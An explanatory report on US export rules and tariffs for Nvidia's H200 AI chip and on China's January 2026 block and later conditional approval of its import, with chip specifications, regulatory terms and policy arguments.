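# China's block and conditional approval of Nvidia H200 imports in January 2026

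## The H200 chip and Nvidia's trade with China before December 2025

In January 2026 the Chinese government stopped imports of the H200, a chip that the American company Nvidia sells for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models, and about two weeks later it agreed to let some in. The United States had just set terms for exporting the chip to China. Chinese customs authorities told customs agents, the brokers who clear goods at the border, that the H200 was not allowed into the country. At the end of the month Beijing reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, three of China's largest internet companies, permission to buy a total of more than 400,000 H200s. The AI developer DeepSeek then got permission to buy an unreported number. Officials had not yet settled the conditions in either case, and few of the chips arrived. By November 2026 several Chinese companies had about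 10,000 H200s each, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, and Nvidia had stopped shipping.

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced the company's halt in shipments to China on an earnings call on 17 November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Chinese decisions are harder to confirm because nearly everything about them comes from people who spoke anonymously to Reuters and other outlets. Reuters cited three such sources for the customs order, in a story The Standard published as *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, and three for the approvals two weeks later, in TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026).

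### What the H200 does, and how it compares

Training an AI model from data and running the finished model for users, called inference, both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that do these multiplications in parallel, next to fast memory that holds the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Computing speed is usually given in teraflops (TFLOPS), or trillions of operations per second. A chip is faster when it works with less precise numbers, which have fewer bits, so speeds are comparable only at the same bit length. Memory capacity limits how large a model fits on one chip, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which parameters move from the memory to the arithmetic units.

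Training processes large batches of text at once, so each parameter fetched from memory is used in many calculations, and arithmetic speed tends to be the bottleneck. In inference, a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chip may have to read all the parameters again for each token, so memory bandwidth is often the bottleneck.

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and is essentially an H100, the earlier Hopper flagship, with better memory. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists the two processors as the same. According to Nvidia, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, nearly double the H100's capacity and 1.4 times its bandwidth. By January 2026, the H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Reuters still ranked it as the company's second most powerful AI chip.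 The H20 is a weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China to fit US export limits.

| | H20 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing speed at 8 bits (TFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| Total processing performance | 2,368 | 15,832 | 36,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 192 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |

The H20 figures come from a reseller's listings that Tom's Hardware found when the chip went on sale, and the B200 figures come from a comparison table on the hardware site 3DTested. The US government measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is TFLOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Here, TPP is the first row multiplied by eight.

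Published comparisons of the H200 with the H20 differ by a factor of two because some use an H200 speed that assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips parameters that developers have set to zero in a regular pattern. Nvidia's own sheet lists this speed as 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits. Ordinary calculations run at half that speed, as Lockwood's table shows. In *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), the semiconductor research firm TechInsights compared the higher figure with the H20's 296 TFLOPS and concluded that the H200 delivers 13 times the computing performance. Without sparsity, the ratio is about 6.7, which fits the "roughly six times" in Reuters's reports.

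The two chips are much closer in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, so it fits on either. Reading all the parameters once takes about 15 milliseconds on an H200 and 17.5 on an H20, which limits a single user's output to roughly 69 and 57 tokens a second, respectively. These limits account only for memory bandwidth; real systems are slower per user and serve many users at once. For training, matching the arithmetic of one H200 would take nearly seven H20s, not counting the difficulty of linking them. The H20 was therefore respectable for inference but poor for training, while the H200 is good at both. A B200 has about 2.3 times the H200's computing speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth, and it can also calculate at 4 bits, which Hopper chips cannot.

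### US controls and the chip Nvidia built around them

The US government began restricting this trade in August 2022, when it required export licences for the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). An export licence is permission to send a controlled chip to a named buyer. That October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that issues these licences, introduced a broader rule. For these purposes, "China" includes Hong Kong and Macau.

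Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for Chinese customers, first the A800 and H800. New US rules in October 2023 barred both, so Nvidia designed the H20, and it was taking pre-orders by early 2024, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. The H20's design fits the US limits, which measured total processing performance and "performance density", or that performance relative to the size of the chip. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to about 15 per cent of the H200's but kept the memory fast. The H20 moves data at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The H200, which uses the H100's processor, was far too fast for the new limits, and Nvidia had no general route for selling it to China until President Donald Trump's decision of December 2025.

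H20 sales reached $4.6 billion, about a tenth of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). The trade stopped that same quarter, after the US government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 now needed a licence. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. US officials worried that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one (SiliconANGLE, 2025). One group quoted by Reuters argued that this had already happened, writing that Tencent had installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, "very likely in breach" of existing controls.

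The April licence requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which chips exchange data) or a combination of the two. US officials had started to control the qualities that Nvidia had preserved in the H20. The requirement had the effect of a ban for some months, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

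The US government reversed the policy in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in Washington and then travelled to Beijing. Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. Fortune (2025) described the change as part of a trade-war truce with China. Nvidia says the government granted the licences in August. Unusually, US officials expected the government to receive 15 per cent or more of the revenue in return, though they never published a regulation to that effect.

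Under those licences Nvidia sold about $60 million worth of H20s, a little over 1 per cent of what it had sold in the quarter before the April rule. The trade had not recovered even though the United States again permitted it, and Beijing was a good part of the reason.

### Beijing turns buyers away from the H20

On 31 July 2025, just as the H20 was due to return, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publicly summoned Nvidia over security risks in the chip. It asked Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors", hidden means of reaching or disabling a chip from outside, and to provide supporting documents. The state news agency Xinhua reported the summons the same day, in China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), and gave the legal grounds as China's laws on network security, data security and personal information.

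The notice, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates into English, referred to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to carry tracking features. It also cited unnamed American AI experts, who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. This is weak evidence about the H20, because neither point identifies a flaw in that chip. Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. Chinese buyers still had some reason to worry, because if Congress did require location tracking, a foreign government could map their data centres through the American chips inside.

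After that, Chinese officials relied mostly on purchase guidance, meaning unpublished instructions to companies about what to buy. Reuters dates a "de facto" block on H20 sales to around August 2025, and Huang later put Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero. The best on-the-record confirmation comes from Nvidia's annual report, which told investors that the Chinese government had "discouraged customers from purchasing, importing, or using our data center products" and had encouraged them to buy from Chinese competitors. This deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because companies are legally accountable for what they tell investors. But Nvidia did not name an agency or give a date in that passage. It also had some interest in making the point, since it argues against US export controls on the grounds that they hand the Chinese market to its rivals.

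The pressure on Nvidia widened on 15 September, when China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding against it over its purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker. China had approved the purchase on certain terms. According to Nvidia, the regulators held that it had broken those terms by obeying US export controls, because the controls required it to offer China degraded products and doing so discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers. On that reasoning, it is hard to see how Nvidia could have satisfied both governments without leaving the Chinese market.

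Two days later the Financial Times reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed to stay within US limits. Several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands and had begun testing with Nvidia's server suppliers. The scope of the instruction is less certain than some headlines suggested. Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) carries a correction because the Financial Times removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips from its story.

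On 10 October the Financial Times reported that teams of Chinese customs officers had been strictly checking chip shipments at major ports for the past few weeks. According to China Economic Review's *China launches Nvidia AI chip customs crackdown*, the paper's three sources said the checks began as a way to ensure that companies had stopped ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips, as regulators had advised. Until then, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, customs had done little to stop chips as long as importers paid the duties. One person said officers had since extended the checks to all advanced semiconductors, partly to catch smuggled chips that breached US export rules. The paper had earlier estimated that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's top chips had been smuggled into China in three months.

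The move to the ports mattered because border checks reach every importer, including companies that officials never called to a meeting and those that don't fear officials enough to follow their guidance.

Beijing may not have been the only reason H20 sales were held to $60 million. The unsettled 15 per cent payment may also have slowed sales on the American side, and the revenue figure cannot separate the two causes. Still, the planned orders for the RTX Pro 6000D suggest that at least some Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips if officials had not intervened. China also gave up relatively little by turning down the H20, since Reuters judged in January 2026 that Chinese products, including Huawei's, already rivalled it but remained far behind the H200.

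### Two governments, two permissions

Several Chinese agencies take part in such decisions, and their interests differ. The General Administration of Customs inspects goods and can hold them at the border. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the electronics industry, including the domestic chipmakers that compete with Nvidia. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade policy and trade talks with Washington. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the state economic planner and has a say over large investments. The internet regulator, which led the campaign against the H20, supervises the online companies that are Nvidia's biggest Chinese customers.

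It is unclear which agency has the final say on Nvidia chips. Reuters asked customs, MIIT and the NDRC for comment on the January 2026 stop, and MIIT and the commerce ministry for comment on the approvals two weeks later. None had replied when the stories were published. The requests indicate which agencies the reporters thought might be responsible, but do not establish who made the decision.

To sell the chip legally in China, Nvidia needs a US export licence and its customer needs a Chinese import approval, which is Beijing's permission for a named company to buy the chip and bring it into mainland China. Either government can therefore block a sale. Nvidia told investors that it would remain shut out of China's data-centre market unless it could offer a product that both governments approved.

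US permission to export is much better documented than Chinese permission to import. BIS publishes rules with numerical thresholds, and Nvidia, as a listed American company, has to disclose licensing changes that affect its business. As far as anyone has reported, Chinese officials had published nothing comparable for the H20 by late 2025, neither a list of barred chips nor a procedure for seeking an exemption. Chinese companies learned whether they could buy the chip when officials called them.

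The US and Chinese permissions also apply at different borders. Under US rules, a shipment to Hong Kong counts as an export to China and needs the licence. Chinese customs treats Hong Kong as outside the mainland, so a chip there still has to be imported. An H200 can therefore leave the United States with all the required US paperwork and still be stopped in Hong Kong.

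## What the United States allowed, and on what terms

Trump (2025) first announced the permission in a Truth Social post on 8 December 2025. He said he had told China's president, Xi Jinping, that the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively" and that 25 per cent would go to the United States. Trump presented the policy as good for American jobs, manufacturers and taxpayers. He also complained that the Biden administration had made companies spend billions of dollars on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. The H20 was one of these products, but it had sold well in China until April 2025.

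Trump had discussed the matter with advisers for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). Samant (2025) reported for the Indian outlet NewsX that the deal excluded Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their successors, Rubin. Shakil and Jones (2025), in Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says*, reported that the Commerce Department was finalising the details and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other American companies. Trump had not explained what the 25 per cent was a share of, who would pay it or how many chips could be exported. A month later, it was still unclear what his national security conditions meant, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

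### From presumed denial to case-by-case review

The post did not change the law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) continued to review applications to export H200s to China under a presumption of denial. BIS changed that policy with a final rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which it released on 13 January and put into force on 15 January. A BIS press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), linked the rule to Trump's announcement.

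Under a presumption of denial, licensing officers refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) reports that some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" exports. Case-by-case review has no such default. Nvidia still had to apply for licences under the new rule, and BIS could turn down an application that met every condition. An application without the required certifications is still subject to the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, and it later granted licences for named Chinese buyers.

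The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that BIS still presumes denial when the same chips are shipped to China from another country. Nvidia therefore cannot count on case-by-case review if it ships H200s straight from the factory in Taiwan.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. If Nvidia applied to send H200s to a ByteDance data centre in Beijing, BIS would consider the application on its merits, but it would presume denial if the same chips were going to a ByteDance data centre in Malaysia. BIS gave no reason in the rule for being stricter about sites abroad, and it is hard to think of a security reason, since American officials could presumably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily.

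### Which chips fall below the ceilings

To qualify, a chip must have both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth ("total DRAM bandwidth" in the rule) below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200's TPP is 15,832, based on the 8-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOPS without sparsity (1,979 × 8) listed by Lenovo Press, the server maker's technical documentation site. Lenovo's 16-bit figure of 990 TFLOPS gives 15,840 (990 × 16), and the difference is due to rounding. The H200 is about 25 per cent below the TPP ceiling, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is 26 per cent below the other limit. With sparsity, its TPP would be 31,664, which exceeds the ceiling. Since BIS names the H200 as a chip that qualifies, the ceiling must apply to TPP calculated without sparsity.

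The B200, the Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists 4,500 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 9,000 at 4 bits. Both give a TPP of 36,000, about 71 per cent over the limit. The chip's bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second is 23 per cent over the bandwidth limit.

BIS does not explain why it set the ceiling at 21,000 TPP when the H200 needs less than 16,000. It probably did so to admit AMD's MI325X, which the rule also lists as eligible. The tariff that Trump imposed the next day covers two narrow ranges of performance, one around the H200 and the other from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP. If the tariff covers the MI325X, the chip must fall in the upper range, which would mean that BIS set the ceiling just above the fastest chip it meant to admit.

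The ceiling leaves room for a chip about a third faster than the H200, and Nvidia has previously designed chips to fit the limits in force. BIS therefore limited the rule to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. The volume limit has a similar effect because it ties Chinese sales to American sales of the same chip, so a chip made only for China would have an allowance of zero.

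### The volume cap and American supply

Nvidia may send China and Macau no more than half as much computing power, measured as total processing performance (TPP), as it has shipped in the same product to American customers for use in the United States. Every standard H200 has the same TPP, so Nvidia may send at most one to China or Macau for every two it has shipped for American use. H200s sold in Europe, or to an American company for a data centre in the Gulf, do not raise the limit.

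The count runs from Nvidia's first shipment of the chip to American customers to the date of the application. The American total can't fall, so if American companies stopped buying H200s and moved to Blackwell, the allowance would stop growing but would not shrink. To cover the 400,000 chips that Beijing reportedly approved in late January, Nvidia would need to have shipped at least 800,000 H200s for use in the United States, and more to cover any other Chinese orders. Applicants give BIS the American total, but the rule does not require them to publish it.

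Nvidia must also show that sales to China will not delay existing or new orders from American customers for any of its advanced chips, including Blackwell, beyond normal delivery times. It must certify that production for China will not take foundry capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American users. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and Nvidia relies on one company, TSMC in Taiwan, for both its older and newer chips.

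H200s already in stock easily meet the foundry condition. Newly made ones are harder to justify while American companies are waiting for Blackwell chips, because Nvidia would have to argue that the production lines used could not have made chips for those companies. How strict the condition is depends on how BIS interprets "diverted", which the rule does not define.

### Testing, buyers and uses

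Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as Nvidia described them. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and not be controlled by a Chinese parent company. It may earn nothing from the sale except its testing fee. It checks the TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and how fast chips exchange data. It may choose a representative sample from each batch rather than test every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and an exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

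BIS's press release describes the laboratory test as one of "performance and security", and the White House called it a security review, but the rule requires the laboratory to assess only the chip's technical capabilities, not who uses it in China. The test would catch Nvidia shipping a faster chip than it had declared, which is fairly unlikely because the H200 has been on the open market since 2024.

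Nvidia must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. It must confirm that no company on the relevant US blacklists is a party to the sale, and describe the buyer's physical security and "know your customer" procedures, which are the checks the buyer runs on its own clients.

Much of this concerns remote access, because a barred organisation could rent time on an H200 without owning one. Nvidia must list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, as Alibaba and Tencent do, Nvidia must verify that barred users will not get remote access to models trained on the chips. It must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the "weights", or parameters, of such models to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless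 BIS agrees.

Read literally, the last condition would stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on H200s, because publication transfers them to everyone. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. BIS may not have intended this, but the text contains no exception for open release.

These checks depend heavily on what Chinese buyers tell Nvidia. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by methods it considers appropriate, but it does not name any, and the rule does not require inspections in China. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, told Axios that the loss of career technical experts over the past year had badly weakened the agency's ability to run export controls. A spokesperson for Representative Jefferson Shreve, a Republican, promoted a bill to give it more staff. Since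 members of both parties think BIS is understaffed, it seems unlikely that the agency could verify the client lists of several large Chinese cloud companies.

### How the government collects its 25 per cent

Trump imposed the 25 per cent tariff separately from the BIS rule, which does not mention it. His proclamation of 14 January, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), applied the tariff to certain advanced chips entering the United States from 15 January, the day the BIS rule took effect.

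An H200 bound for China therefore goes through the United States first. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and the importer pays US customs 25 per cent of its declared value. A laboratory tests a sample from the batch, Nvidia sends BIS the certificate, and the chips leave for China under an export licence. On a chip declared at $20,000, for example, the government would collect $5,000. The tariff applies to the value at import, which may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, so it is not necessarily a quarter of Nvidia's Chinese revenue.

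Two provisions prevent Nvidia from avoiding the payment. The proclamation rules out drawback, a refund of most of the duty that importers can usually claim when they re-export goods. The BIS rule also requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States. This apparently excludes foreign trade zones, where companies can hold goods without paying duty, because tariff law treats them as outside that territory.

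The tariff has little effect on chips for American use. The proclamation exempts imports for US data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, and it lets the commerce secretary add others. *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes it as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

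It is also very narrow in the chips it covers. The instructions to importers, in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, apply it to chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The other range runs from 20,800 to 21,100 TPP, with a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of what the tariff covers. Setting Nvidia's chips against both sets of limits shows how closely the tariff follows the H200:

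| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Below both export ceilings | Within a tariff range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200, standard version | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 NVL | 13,364 | 4,800 | Yes | No |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No | No |

The H100's slower memory puts it outside the tariff. The H200 NVL is a slower version of the H200 for air-cooled servers. Nvidia lists it at 3,341 TFLOPS at 8 bits with sparsity, or about 1,670 without, and multiplying the latter by eight gives a TPP just under the tariff's lower limit. If customs officers go by Nvidia's published speeds, importers could ship that version through the United States to China without paying the 25 per cent tariff. This may be an oversight, since Trump did not distinguish between versions in his announcement.

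### Why the government taxes an import and not the sale

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports. The export control law separately forbids BIS to charge a fee in connection with a licence application. When the government arranged in August 2025 to take 15 per cent of H20 revenue, the Cato Institute's *Trump's Unconstitutional Export Tax* argued that the payment "surely" counted as a tax on exports. A tariff on chips entering the United States at least has the form of an import tax, which presidents can impose under existing law.

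Trump relied on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 for that authority. It allows a president to "adjust the imports" of a product if the commerce secretary finds that they threaten national security. The secretary's report reached Trump on 22 December, two weeks after he had announced the 25 per cent figure. It found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs and depends too much on foreign suppliers.

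Section 232 is a fairly secure legal basis for tariffs in general. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had based on an emergency powers law, but said in the same decision that Section 232 does authorise duties. It is less clear that the law covers this tariff. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the government requires the chips to come to the United States for testing and then taxes them for arriving. It may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", whereas the law provides for imposing tariffs to adjust imports. The narrow ranges strengthen this objection. If dependence on foreign chips is the threat, it is odd to tax the H200 but not Blackwell chips.

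The constitutional question is whether the tariff is in substance an export tax. The Supreme Court has struck down taxes on the shipping documents and insurance of exported goods because they burdened exporting directly, but it has allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as a tax on a company's whole net income. Defenders can argue that the tariff is not limited to exports. Nvidia could avoid it by having the chips made in the United States, and it might also apply to some chips for American use. The customs instructions define a US data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI, so an established company importing H200s for a smaller site might owe the tariff unless another exemption applied. But that is a marginal case, and the tariff looks much more like a charge for selling to China.

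A court may never rule on whether the payments are lawful, so the arrangement could remain in place for years even if it is unlawful. Nvidia has the clearest standing to sue, but if it won, the government could refuse the licences. Two Nvidia shareholders went to a Delaware court in January 2026, arguing that export control law prohibits such payments, but they asked only for access to company records.

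### The American case for selling

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, argued in the agency's press release that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Much of that ecosystem is software. AI developers who use Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, its programming platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retuning their code. Supporters of sales reason that Chinese developers will put off that work as long as they can buy Nvidia's chips. Huawei would then have fewer customers, less money for its next chip and fewer programmers finding faults in its software.

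This argument predates the H200 decision. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) recorded a constituent's warning, passed on by a member of Congress, that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American chips. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, but it tightened the controls on AI chips anyway.

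The plan needs Beijing's cooperation. On the day of Trump's announcement, a Reuters story, *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025), noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology, so it was unclear whether new sales would follow. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, seems to have recognized this problem. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, a Bloomberg item on the BIS rule, linked to a story in which Sacks said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting the American strategy.

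Even if Beijing cooperates, the effect of H200 sales on Huawei depends on what limits Huawei's own sales. If Huawei has chips it can't sell, each H200 may take a customer from it. If it already sells every chip its factories can produce, H200s don't reduce its sales and only add to the computing power in China. The case for selling is then much weaker, though the software argument still has some merit, because developers with access to both kinds of chip would probably still write for Nvidia's first.

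Supporters also point to the financial benefits. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia could regain billions of dollars in lost business, and the government would take its 25 per cent. Critics do not dispute the revenue but object to the precedent. The United States had previously rejected Chinese efforts to negotiate over export controls, according to another Congressional Research Service report. Accepting payment to relax one security measure makes it harder for Washington to tell Beijing that the others are not negotiable.

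### The case against

In 2023, BIS itself described chips of this kind as critical to weapons development and surveillance. The agency wrote that China wanted advanced chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek refine its models and that these models had later assisted the Chinese military, according to Domino Theory, an Asia-focused news site. The site also noted that Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of companies that work with China's military.

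The administration answers Moolenaar's complaint with the conditions in the BIS rule, which bars military users and requires buyers to screen their clients. Those conditions do not settle the complaint, because a civilian company can lawfully train a model and publish it, and the army can then download it without using an H200. The limits on transferring weights apply to companies that rent out computing power, so a developer that trains only for itself may fall outside them. Tencent's place on the Pentagon's list does not automatically disqualify it, because the rule relies on other lists and definitions. The conditions are more useful against direct military purchases, which are probably the smaller part of the risk.

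Opponents also expect H200 sales to narrow the American lead in computing power. The rule's supporters can answer that the best chips stay out of China, that American customers come first and that the volume cap limits the total. But withholding the newest generation offers limited protection, because about 2.3 H200s can do as much arithmetic as one B200. A Chinese developer with enough H200s can make up much of the difference, though it will need more electricity and networking. The number of chips therefore matters at least as much as their generation, and the cap is loose. BIS wrote that its conditions should ensure that China's capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States", a standard that could be met even if the United States lost most of its lead.

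Some members of Congress wanted to take the decision away from the administration. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026, according to the business news site PYMNTS. The bill would let Congress review and block licences for advanced AI chips and would require automatic denial of licences for the next generation of chips. The full House passed a separate bill that month, the Remote Access Security Act, to control Chinese companies' use of American chips through cloud services abroad. That bill addresses a weakness in the case against sales, which is that a ban on exporting H200s would achieve less if Chinese developers could rent the same chips in another country.

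## How Beijing stopped the chips in January

Chinese officials began discussing the H200 almost as soon as Trump announced that he would allow its sale to China, five weeks before the United States published its export rule on 13 January 2026. According to Reuters' *Beijing to Limit Use of Nvidia H200 Chips* (2025), the Financial Times reported on 9 December 2025, citing two people, that regulators in Beijing were looking for ways to give companies limited access to the chip.

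On 10 December the state planner (NDRC) and the industry ministry (MIIT) led meetings at which officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they would want. The officials promised guidance after reviewing the answers. This account comes from the technology news site The Information, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China holds 'emergency meetings' to discuss Nvidia H200 purchases*. Regulators were considering limiting each company's Nvidia purchases relative to the Chinese chips it had bought or planned to buy, and keeping the H200 out of sensitive industries such as finance and energy.

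Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, wrote on 12 December 2025 that officials were "struggling mightily" over whether to allow imports and on what conditions. Reuters reported in *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025) that by the end of the month officials had not approved any shipments, but had not signalled immediate opposition either. One proposal would allow imports with a bundling ratio, which would require companies to buy a set share of Chinese-made chips with each H200 order.

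### From a pause to "unless necessary"

Nvidia's Jensen Huang was optimistic at the CES trade show in Las Vegas in early January. *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) quotes him as saying that H200s were "flowing through the line". He expected purchase orders, rather than an announcement from Beijing, to show that Chinese companies had permission to buy: "if the purchase orders come, it's because they're able to place purchase orders."

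On 7 January, The Information reported that Beijing had asked some technology companies to pause H200 orders. The next day, a source confirmed the pause to Reuters and said regulators were still deciding how many domestic chips each customer would have to buy (*Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China*). The Information's sources added that Beijing wanted to stop companies from stockpiling H200s too early, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

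At that point the pause looked temporary. Bloomberg reported on 8 January that China was expected to approve imports for commercial use as early as that quarter, while keeping the chips from the military, government agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies. If Beijing planned to approve purchases on new terms, it would have good reason to hold back orders until it had settled those terms.

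Officials took a much harder line on Tuesday 13 January. Reuters reported the next day that they had summoned Chinese technology companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now", but thought this might change. Reuters did not name the companies or the agency that held the meetings.

The Information reported on the same Tuesday that the government would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as research and development in partnership with universities. One of Reuters' sources said that officials were still discussing such exemptions. According to The Decoder's summary, officials had not defined "necessary", perhaps deliberately, to leave themselves room to loosen the restriction. A company that wanted to train a commercial model therefore could not know whether its need counted,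 and could either ask or avoid the risk by not ordering.

The meetings and the release of the BIS rule both happened on 13 January, but the meetings probably came first. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so its working day ends at about five in the morning Washington time. If officials met during office hours, they were acting on what they had known since December, without the final text of the American conditions.

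### The instruction at the border

Reuters also reported on 14 January that customs authorities had told customs agents that week that the H200 was not permitted to enter China. It cited three people briefed on the matter, but it is unclear whether any of them heard the instruction directly. Two of them and another source also described the meetings with companies, so the whole story seems to rest on four people.

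"Customs agents" most likely means customs brokers, the private companies and their staff who file import paperwork for others. "Customs agent" is an ordinary trade term for a broker, and a reporter describing an order from customs to its own staff would more naturally have written "officers". Deutsche Welle's Chinese report, by 德正 (2026), *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境*, uses 报关人员, people who file customs declarations. The article is based on Reuters, so this is only a translator's reading, but the translator knows the Chinese terms. Some outlets read the phrase differently, including All About Industries, whose *H200 in China* says the authorities instructed "border officials".

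Fintool's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 Imports Days After US Approval* (2026) is more specific, reporting that customs in Shenzhen, the mainland city next to Hong Kong, told logistics companies on 14 January that it could not accept clearance applications for the H200. This would fit the broker reading well, but it is weak evidence because the article was written by a software agent and gives no source for the claim.

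The South China Morning Post gives some separate support for a stop at the border. It cited three people who said customs officials were holding H200s there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*, though the same people may have spoken to both news organisations. It is also unclear which chips customs could have been holding, because the American rule that opened the way to export licences took effect only on 15 January. Any H200s at the Chinese border in mid-January had therefore probably come through unofficial channels. Beijing seems to have closed the border to licensed chips before Nvidia had shipped any.

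### What the Chinese government said in public

Customs, MIIT and the NDRC were silent, and the foreign ministry came closest to an official comment. Its press conference transcript for 14 January has nothing on the H200. The next day, the news agency AFP asked about Trump's approval of the sales and the 25 per cent payment. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that China "has made clear its position more than once" on American chip exports and tariffs, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on January 15, 2026* (2026).

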